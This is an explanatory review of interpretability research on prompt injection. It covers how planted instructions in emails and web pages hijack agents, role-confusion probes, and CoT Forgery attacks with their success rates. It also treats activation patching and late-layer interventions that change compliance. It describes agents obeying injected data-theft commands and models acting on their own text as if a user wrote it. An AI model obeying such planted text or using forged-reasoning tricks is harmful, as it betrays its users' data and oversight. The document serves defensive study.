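# Interpretability and prompt injection: explaining why language models obey planted instructions, and what this proves about security

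## How planted instructions reach a model, and how researchers look inside it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that continues text one small unit at a time. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model should only process, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model carries it out against the wishes of its user or operator. The attack matters most for agents, language models with tools that can send mail, move money or edit files, because a hijacked agent acts with its user's permissions. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a model computes internally as well as the text it produces. Researchers might use it to explain why a model follows a planted instruction, detect such instructions when they arrive, and find a fix.

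### One email, one stream of tokens

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest message in the inbox. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, describes a case much like this one. The assistant's developer has written a system message that sets out the job and lists functions for reading, sending and forwarding mail. The model writes a call to the reading function, and ordinary software runs the call and pastes the email into the model's input. The email contains a proposal to meet at ten, followed by a command to forward everything in the inbox to an outside address. A vulnerable model writes the forwarding calls, and the software runs them. The attacker only needs to be able to send the user an email.

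Planted instructions have caused real products to leak private data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe two cases. In one, a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. In the other, a message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish material from private repositories.

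The model receives the system message, the user's request and the email as a single sequence of tokens, the units into which software splits text, rather than as separate documents. A token may be a word or a fragment of one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Role tags mark the source of each part of the sequence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents the format for two models whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Each message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a marker for the beginning of the content, the content itself and an end marker. In the email case, the sequence contains the system message, the user's request, the assistant's function call and the tool output with the email inside it. It ends with another start marker and the assistant's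 role name, and the model continues from there.

Each role carries an intended level of authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the convention: a user tag marks external text that needs a response, a reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, which it may act on, and a tool tag marks outside content that the model may use in its answer but should never obey.

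Nothing in the architecture enforces that convention. The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model uses the same vector for a token whatever its role, so the word "forward" starts out identical in the user's request and in a stranger's email. The role tag is also a token with its own vector, and it affects how the model handles the email only to the extent that the model has learned to use it during training. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and no step in the computation checks a sentence's role before the sentence can influence those probabilities.

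Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command so that the database cannot execute it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only ever predict the next token, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Zverev and colleagues are more hopeful and propose building the separation into the model's vectors.

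### Injections, jailbreaks and the instruction hierarchy

A direct prompt injection comes from the user, such as someone who types an instruction into a translation service to make it do a different job. An indirect prompt injection is in content that the model fetches or receives from elsewhere. The email is one example, and David C gives another, in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

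A jailbreak instead targets the safety behaviour that developers trained into the model, such as refusing to help with phishing. It often contradicts no earlier instruction. The categories overlap, however. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role, such as the system message.

Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text in a tool output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. An email asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is therefore not an injection, even though it is phrased as an instruction, because it addresses a human reader. A model is exposed to an injection when the injected text is in its input, and it complies when it follows that text. A model can be exposed a thousand times and comply once, so evidence about exposure is weak evidence about compliance, and vice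 versa.

Developers' main defence within the model itself has been to train it to rank its sources of instructions. Wallace and colleagues introduced this instruction hierarchy in 2024, with system messages at the top, then user messages, and tool outputs at the bottom. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic example. When instructions were compatible, they split a compound request (a poem, in Spanish, twenty lines long) into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack excluded from training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. However, the model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks,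 and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

Researchers still use the method, now with stronger attacks during training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that rewrote its conflicting messages as GPT-5-Mini improved. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed in nearly 12% of cases.

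Guo and colleagues also state the hierarchy as a procedure. It starts with every possible response, then goes through the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool) and keeps only the responses that satisfy each role's instructions. If none would remain, it skips that role's instructions. This procedure settles only conflicts. A response that summarises the email and also forwards the inbox satisfies both the user and the attacker, so on a literal reading the planted command still applies unless a higher role forbids it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by assuming that every instruction in a web page or tool result is illegitimate, which is safer but too strict for an agent whose user has asked it to follow the steps in a document.

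### What happens between input and output

Between the first vectors and the final probabilities lies a stack of layers. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers, and its vector for each token has 2,880 entries. A layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones, and the feed-forward part then computes on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that came in. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

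h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the attention part's contribution and m(l) the feed-forward part's. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, also known as a hidden state.

In a simplified example with three entries per vector, the last token before the reply has the starting vector (1.0, 0.0, 0.2). Attention adds (0.3, −0.4, 0.5) and the feed-forward part adds (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), which gives an activation of (1.5, −0.5, 1.0). If the email had contained no command, that token would have been the same marker with the same starting vector, but attention would have gathered different information from the email, and the activation might have been (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In gpt-oss-20b, one token produces 24 × 2,880 = 69,120 such numbers, and an email of 200 tokens produces nearly 14 million.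 Very few of these numbers have an obvious meaning on their own.

Because attention only reaches backwards, the last input position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) observes. This makes it a natural place to look for anything that depends on the whole context. Distance can also limit access to role tags. In gpt-oss-20b, attention alternates between layers that cover the full context and layers that cover a window of 128 tokens. In half of the layers, most words in a long email are therefore too far from the opening tool tag to draw on it directly. Information about the source has to reach them through the full-context layers or pass along from word to word.

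### Reading an activation and replacing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from an activation. The usual form is linear. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes it as logistic regression, which, with a constant term added, is

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ converts w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.4) and b = −1. For the activation from the email with the command, w·h is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6. Adding b gives 1.6, so the probe's output is σ(1.6) = 0.83. For the clean email, w·h + b is −0.6 and the output is 0.35. A monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 would flag only the email with the command.

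To build such probes, Kale and Vishwanath ran agents through tasks with and without injections, about 23,000 runs per model. For the standard type of probe, they recorded the activation at every layer just before each action in the attacked runs, at the last token before the agent's reply. They labeled each of these points 1 if the latest tool output contained injected text and 0 if it did not. They then fitted one probe per layer, which for gpt-oss-20b means 24 probes with 2,881 adjustable numbers each. The labels show whether the agent had just been exposed to an injection, not whether it obeyed.

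A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in the activation in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Lincroft and colleagues explain the procedure with three runs. In the first, the model processes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and predicts "Paris". In the second, it processes a matching sentence about the Colosseum and predicts "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum sentence with one activation, at one layer and one token, copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in that context. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information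 lies elsewhere. The result of one patch may not generalize, so researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

The same experiment works on the email. Here, the later layers of the toy model depend only on the third entry of the activation, and the probability of a forwarding call is σ(4 × third entry − 3). With the planted command, that entry is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Copying in the activation from the clean run lowers the entry to 0.5 and the probability to 0.27, so the model is now more likely to ignore the command than obey it. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a patch reverses the model's choice. If a patch does so in 130 of 200 cases, the flip rate is 65%.

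Patching only part of the vector shows how the two tools differ. Copying the first two entries from the clean run and leaving the third alone lowers the probe's output from 0.83 to 0.40, below the alarm threshold, but the probability of forwarding stays at 0.73. Copying only the third entry lowers the probability of forwarding to 0.27, but the probe still raises the alarm at 0.80. In this toy example, the probe detects a real trace of the injection, but that trace has little to do with what the model does next. Real activations have thousands of entries, and researchers rarely know in advance which combinations matter, but they can run the same test with a directional edit, which changes an activation along one chosen direction while the model runs.

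### Scoring detectors and attacks

A probe gives each input a score, and inputs that score above a chosen threshold are flagged as attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. A common way to compare detectors without choosing a threshold is AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless emails score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one of the three attacks and flags one of the three harmless emails.

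Because attacks are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 1% of a million tool outputs are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. If only one output in a thousand is an attack, the same detector raises about ten false alarms for every correct one. These false alarms take time to check because, as Kale and Vishwanath point out, a probe usually serves as a first filter, and each alarm goes to a slower check, such as a second language model that takes about a second per item.

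Attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the model carries out the attacker's goal. Measuring it requires an environment where an agent can take harmful actions on simulated data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the environment that many later studies use. It simulates four applications, with data such as an inbox and bank accounts, and pairs every user task in an application with every attacker task there.

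| Application | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user might want the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to transfer money to the attacker's account. The injected text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in an email body or a file that the agent must open to do its job. Afterwards, fixed code checks the simulated application to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a language model as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

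They report attack success alongside two measures of usefulness: the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without these figures, because attacks also fail against an agent that does nothing. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones were often easier to attack, because weaker agents failed at the attacker's task as readily as at the user's.

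The environment has grown and stayed in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it risks giving every study the same blind spots. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of guard models that screen an agent's actions, added a newer environment, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that help with the user's request. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool output would make an agent less useful there.

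Whether any of this helps against prompt injection depends on three questions. Can researchers explain the failure by finding the internal state that leads a model to comply and showing that changing it changes the behaviour? Can a monitor detect the failure in traffic unlike its training examples, with few enough false alarms to be usable? Can either result support a security claim by providing evidence that a system keeps a stated property against a stated attacker, who may know the defence and adapt the attack to it?

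## How models represent who is speaking

A role tag marks where text came from, but the text's wording and style also give clues to its source. Users ask for things, web pages describe them, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer often has a distinctive clipped style. In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Ye and colleagues argue that models infer a text's source more from clues like these than from its tag. Untrusted text that sounds like a trusted role then gains that role's authority, a failure they call role confusion. On this account, an assistant forwards the inbox because the command in the email reads like a request from its user, and that resemblance outweighs the tool tag around the email.

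The history of the tags makes this plausible. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that around 2020 people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to get an answer instead of a continuation. This worked because models had seen dialogue in that format during training. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tags that only their software can insert. In most conversations tag and style agree, so a model that relied on style alone would make few mistakes. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Charles Ye (charlescye) suspects that models pick up these habits in pretraining, before developers train them to follow instructions, and that the habits are hard to override in later training.

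### Building a probe for roles

Ye and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations make poor training data for these probes because text in user tags also looks like questions, and text in reasoning tags also looks like analysis. A probe trained on such conversations could score well just by recognising questions, and its output would then be weak evidence about the tags.

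The researchers avoided this by holding the text fixed. They took 250 passages of neutral text, each 1,024 tokens long, from large public text collections and wrapped every passage in each of five role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens, for each model. A probe that used only the wording would therefore be right one time in five. Any higher accuracy must come from the tag's effect on the activations of the words inside it.

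A probe could still have predicted a token's role from its position. Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the final answer always starts later than the reasoning. The researchers inserted random filler before the other roles' tags so that position did not predict the role. They also discarded the activations of the tag tokens themselves, because a probe could have read the role directly from those.

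At each layer they then fitted one linear probe, which extends the two-way probe of the previous section to five options:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

Each role r has its own weights w_r and constant b_r, and the sum runs over all five roles, so the five probabilities add up to 1. If a token's weighted sums are 4 for reasoning, 2 for user, 1 each for assistant and tool, and 0 for system, the probability of reasoning is 54.6/68.4, or 0.80. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's CoTness, after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Most of the published figures come from a middle layer.

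The team accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages outside its training set and could also identify the roles in real conversations, a kind of text it had never seen. The second test helps rule out probes that have learned some quirk of the artificial data. However, style and tags agree in real conversations, so this test could also favour probes that respond to style. Cases where style and tags disagree are needed to show which one a probe responds to.

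### Removing and swapping the tags

The main demonstration uses a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with questions from a user and reasoning and answers from gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the words of the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the answers. Ye and colleagues then removed every tag and reran the text. The reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe was trained only on the effects of tags. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning again scored 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

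They conclude that tags and style activate a single internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. A probe cannot quite establish that there is only one feature. Suppose a reasoning tag adds 1 to each of two entries in the activation, while a reasoning-like style adds 3 to the first entry and nothing to the second. A probe trained on neutral text weights the entries equally, because both track the tag equally well. Neutral text in reasoning tags then scores 2, and reasoning-like text in user tags scores 3. The probe rates the user-tagged text as more reasoning-like, even though the second entry still correctly shows that the reasoning tag is missing. Style can therefore dominate the probe's reading of the role even when the model has not lost track of the tag. A footnote in the paper includes a similar caveat, that the features are the same only up to overlapping linear projections.

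One conversation is also little evidence, and user-style text inside tool output is the case that matters most for agents. The researchers therefore took user messages from 200 conversations in two public datasets and had each of four models write its own replies. They then compared the conversations under their correct tags with the same conversations placed entirely in tool tags.

| Model | User text in user tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Toolness | Assistant text in tool tags: Assistantness |
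|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 88% | 9% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 85% | 10% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88% | 79% | 18% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84% | 76% | 20% | 90% |

Tool tags have only a small effect on how the models represent user text, and the effect does not grow in later layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the tags raise the Toolness of user text from 4% to 20%. If tags alone determined the role, Toolness would rise to about 100% and Userness would fall to about zero. All four models are open and have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. How well roles separate also varies by model. Ye and colleagues found a strong linear separation between user and assistant text in every model they tested, but a clean separation for reasoning in fewer of them. gpt-oss-20b separated all roles unusually well, so the tomato conversation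 is a favourable case.

For system messages, position matters as style does for other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the input had a Systemness close to 100%, and the score fell later in the input. A genuine system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This could explain why moving an instruction between the system and user roles often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Ye and colleagues also collected 160 prompts in which system and user instructions conflicted. They used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. This gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens.

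Role confusion can occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues note that Claude models sometimes write text in their own turn that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as if the user had written it. An agent that did this could approve its own request for permission.

### From misread roles to successful attacks

These scores matter for security only if they are related to whether models comply with an attack. Ye and colleagues tested this with CoT Forgery, an attack in which untrusted text imitates the target model's reasoning and presents compliance as already justified. On 313 harmful requests from a standard jailbreak test, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time without the forged reasoning. With it, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time. They also hid a data-theft command in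 web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against most models and 26% against gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

The style of the forgeries mattered far more than the quality of their arguments. Forgeries with absurd reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, and those with plausible reasons succeeded 63% of the time. When another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%, probably because they used its mannerisms more often.

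Smaller rewrites had smaller effects. Changing only the sentence structure lowered success from 61% to 26%, replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. CoTness fell to 42%, 65% and 75% respectively. Across all 626 original and rewritten forgeries, success rose from 9% in the lowest CoTness band to 90% in the highest.

The researchers tested ordinary planted commands differently, because users have no single style to add or remove. They kept one data-theft command word for word and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Many of these stated in plain text that the command came from the user, a tool or the assistant. The researchers planted the completed templates in Wikipedia pages for gpt-oss-20b to summarise and measured Userness over the words of the command alone. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent off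 the file 2% of the time in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the band with the highest. Templates that claimed to carry user text made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by Userness, so a false claim in plain text moved the activations in the same direction as a real user tag.

Those templates might simply be better attacks for some other reason. A logistic regression on the 1,000 attempts partly separates the two explanations:

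log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

With the declared role held fixed, a rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. Declaring the speaker to be a user raises the odds as much as a rise of 0.14 in Userness does. Userness therefore helps predict success even when the template's label is known, but templates also differ in layout and wording, which the regression does not control for.

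Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a related pattern in two newer models. They adapted the role probes to measure the Systemness of planted text and compared attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the two values were much closer, 0.80 and 0.76. These results support the general idea, but they don't replicate the Userness result because they measure a different role.

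### Is the misreading a cause?

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them), repeated the work on a single consumer graphics card and posted the results on LessWrong. The main effects reappeared in gpt-oss-20b in the same direction, but not at the same size. Mogford questions the explanation for them, because style might raise CoTness and compliance separately. In that case, what the probe measures would predict compliance but not cause it.

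To test whether CoTness affects compliance, Mogford left the text unchanged and steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction, using 16 harmful requests with original or rewritten forgeries. This changed CoTness but hardly changed behaviour. With CoTness at about 0.93 in both cases, the original forgeries still succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten ones 25%. These results suggested that CoTness did not drive compliance. As a control, Mogford also steered along the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should affect compliance if any direction does. This changed the number of successes by only one or two out of 16. Because the method failed this control, it could not show that CoTness is irrelevant, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

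Activation patching had the opposite problem. Replacing an original forgery's activations at several layers with those of its rewritten version cut success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. Swapping only the part of the activation that the role probes read, scaled up until it was large enough to have an effect, did no better than swapping a random part. Many kinds of disturbance can break an attack, so breaking one is weak evidence of how it worked. Making a failed attack succeed is harder to do by accident. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable* by patching late-layer activations, although those carry much besides role.

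Mogford adds two observations that need no intervention. About 95% of the difference between the original and rewritten activations lies outside the directions that the role probe reads, and within a single style, CoTness no longer predicts which forgeries succeed. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rewriting a paragraph changes much that has no bearing on compliance, and the remaining 5% could still be the part that matters. The second observation is more serious. If the 626 forgeries form two clusters, one high in CoTness and often successful and the other low in both, then success rises steeply with CoTness in the pooled data even if CoTness makes no difference within either cluster.

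Replying as charlescye, Ye concedes that the directions linear probes find are measurements taken downstream of the model's internal role feature, and that the team's early steering results were not robust. Ye also concedes that rewriting a forgery changes many things at once, which makes other explanations harder to exclude. Ye attributes the lack of prediction within one style to a lack of variation in CoTness. But Ye says the paper's causal claim is that role confusion leads to compliance, which could be true even if the model does not use the probe's direction.

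Ye bases that claim on the 1,000 data-theft attempts and a method from economics called instrumental variables. When researchers cannot directly control a suspected cause, they look for something that changes it and affects the outcome only through it. To study the effects of exercise, for instance, they might send exercise reminders to people chosen at random. In the data-theft experiment, the template serves the same purpose as the reminder. The command stays the same, but changing the template changes the command's Userness, and the success rate changes too. Compliance cannot have caused the Userness, because the probe measures it before the model writes anything. Ye argues that a hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about role, and influence compliance, and that anything that did all three would be role identity or a component of it.

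This argument has a gap, because a hidden factor could explain the result if it differed between templates in step with Userness, even if it did not vary with real role tags. For example, a template that makes the command look like a record of something already done might lower Userness and separately lower compliance, because nothing seems left to do. The experiment is still good evidence that the apparent source of a command affects whether gpt-oss-20b obeys it, since the command itself stays the same. It is weaker evidence that the probes have located the internal state responsible, which an engineer would need to find in order to edit it.

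### Misreading the role, ignoring it or recognising the attack

A model may obey a planted command because it represents tool output as the user's words. In that case, developers need to make the source more distinct inside the model, as Zverev and colleagues propose. But the model may also represent the source correctly and obey anyway, and then a clearer signal will not help unless training also teaches the model to act on it. A model that resists may represent the command as having no authority, or it may only detect a resemblance to attacks in its training. If it only detects familiar attacks, a good score on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

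Models often fail to act on relevant information they have, although Ye and colleagues favour misreading as the explanation for compliance. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that models detect conflicts between system and user instructions but lack a stable rule for preferring the system's. When the conflict involved social cues instead, the models detected it less well but consistently resolved it in favour of the socially dominant party. Yu and colleagues reversed the formatting cues and could still read from a model's activations whether a command was an instruction or data. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues with Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where the model had met an injection and a probe had flagged the exposure, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it.

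These results do not refute the role probes, because recognising a risk is different from identifying where a command came from. Some failures fit either account. In one transcript from Ye and colleagues, the user had warned the agent about malicious content, and the agent noted that it should not upload secrets, but it uploaded them after reading the forged reasoning. The agent might have mistaken the forgery for its own conclusion, or it might have identified the source but ignored that information.

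The team's figures also suggest that misreading the role is not enough to make a model comply. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text kept a Userness of 85% inside tool tags, yet ordinary planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. The two experiments used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but something other than a correct reading of the tag probably stopped those attacks.

Ye and colleagues think models get near-perfect scores on fixed tests by memorising known attacks. They point out that these models fail against people who keep revising their attempts, with attack success rates approaching 100% against the leading models of late 2025. They also cite results from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. A model that ignored every command in tool output, however worded, would not show such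 a gap between fixed and adaptive tests. Memorisation would explain the gap, but so would a fairly good but imperfect sense of role, because a persistent attacker would eventually find wording that defeats it. The role probes cannot settle which explanation fits these models, because the team trained the probes only on open models.

By June 2026, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning, but Ye and colleagues think they do so by learning to distrust their own reasoning, not by reading the tags correctly. charlescye adds, anecdotally, that models better at noticing tampering with their earlier output also tend to resist injections better. A model that cannot separate its own reasoning from a forgery by source has to discount both. This makes the model harder to oversee, because people can use its written reasoning to anticipate its actions only if it acts on what it has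 concluded.

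## Where in the network compliance can be changed

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the internal state that an engineer would have to change to stop a model obeying a planted command. Role probes do not identify this state.

### Overwriting the last token, layer by layer

Wen and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each played a customer-service assistant for a fictional company, with instructions in its system message to answer questions about the company's products and politely decline everything else. The researchers sent 300 queries, which included blunt commands to abandon that role, attacks hidden inside stories or role play, and harmless questions for comparison. The attacks were in the user's own message, so the main experiment concerns direct prompt injection. Most of the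 detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and obeyed 28% of the injections.

For every layer, the researchers averaged the activations of the last prompt token over the runs in which the model had resisted. They then reran each attack that the model had obeyed, put the average in place of the model's own activation at that layer and token, and let the model write its reply:

h_i(l) ← μ_res(l)

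Here h_i(l) is the activation in compliant run i at layer l, and μ_res(l) is the average activation at that layer over the resistant runs. The prompt, the weights and the activations of all earlier tokens stayed the same. A flip is a compliant run that became resistant.

A probe trained to tell attacks from harmless queries was at least 80% accurate at every layer, including the first, but the patches had little effect until much later in the network. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3-4B when the whole activation was replaced, and when only what the layer's attention part or feed-forward part had added was replaced.

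| Layer | Depth | Whole activation | Attention part only | Feed-forward part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 22% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 44% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 67% | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 78% | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 89% | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 100% | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

In the other models too, patches worked mainly in later layers. None responded much to patches in the first 44% of its layers, and the flip rate peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. Peak rates ranged from 77% in Phi-3-mini to 92% in the main run of Qwen3-4B. The peak can shift by several layers when the prompt template changes, so Wen and colleagues rely more on the broad band of late layers than on any single layer. That band stayed in place when they made the model's word choices more random and when the attack appeared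 only in the second turn of a conversation.

An early patch can fail even where a probe already detects the attack, because the patch overwrites only the last token. The words of the attack remain at earlier positions, and attention in any later layer can draw on them again. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, show that the choice of token matters. They gave three Llama models small tasks, such as looking up one of two listed values, and changed a word of the instruction so that the right answer changed. Replacing the activations of that word flipped the answer in early layers, but almost never did past a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token's activation had almost no effect until after that depth, and even then it worked less well than an early patch on the word itself. The late peak that Wen and colleagues found may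 therefore mark where the information reaches the last token. An early intervention on the injected words might also work, but their main experiment did not test one.

The last two columns of the table help show where the model computes the outcome. At layer 24, replacing the contribution of either part alone flipped 21.4% of cases, while replacing the whole activation flipped 90.5%. Most of the effect therefore comes from what earlier layers had already written into the residual stream. Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a point of leverage rather than the site of the computation. In the two-turn conversations, the flip rate rose from 11% at layer 16 to 66% at layer 20 and 87% at layer 24, which suggests that the relevant information builds up at the last token over several layers.

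A full patch in Qwen3-4B replaces 2,560 numbers, but a much smaller change is nearly as effective. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then moved each compliant activation towards the resistant average along only the first k of those directions:

h′ = h + U_k U_kᵀ (μ_res − h)

The columns of U_k are the k directions. One direction flipped 33.3% of cases, four flipped 63.1%, eight flipped 81.0% and sixteen flipped 89.3%. In a slightly different version of the test, the first eight directions flipped 85.7% of cases, while eight random directions with a change of the same size flipped 38.1%. The particular directions matter, but 38.1% is high for random directions, which suggests that general disturbance contributes to the effect. In the 32-billion-parameter model, eight directions flipped 72.5% of cases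 and a full patch flipped 81.3%.

### Patching along the role direction

Replacing a whole activation, or its eight main directions, does not show which property of the text made the difference. Yu and colleagues tested one candidate, the role of a command, meaning whether the user has authorised the command as an instruction or supplied it as data. This is related to, but different from, the role tags that Ye and colleagues studied.

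The prompts present each command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", in two roles, as a request to execute and as a note to summarise, both with and without quotation marks. Sixty commands, six sets of paraphrases, two roles and two formats gave 1,440 prompts per model. In the strictest test, the association between quotation marks and role was the reverse of that in the training prompts, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was still 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

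However, that baseline was not given the words. In these prompts the framing determines the role, so the probe may be detecting whether the user asked the model to execute the text or summarize it. This is useful to an agent, but it is easier to determine than the true source of a sentence inside a long tool output.

The researchers then defined a role direction as the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1:

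d = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖

To see whether this direction influences behaviour, they used 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. The model had to reply with the name of the right tool. At the last input token, they patched the activation from one request (the donor, h_D) into the other (the recipient, h) in two different ways:

h_∥ = h + P(h_D − h)

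h_⊥ = h + (I − P)(h_D − h), with P = d dᵀ

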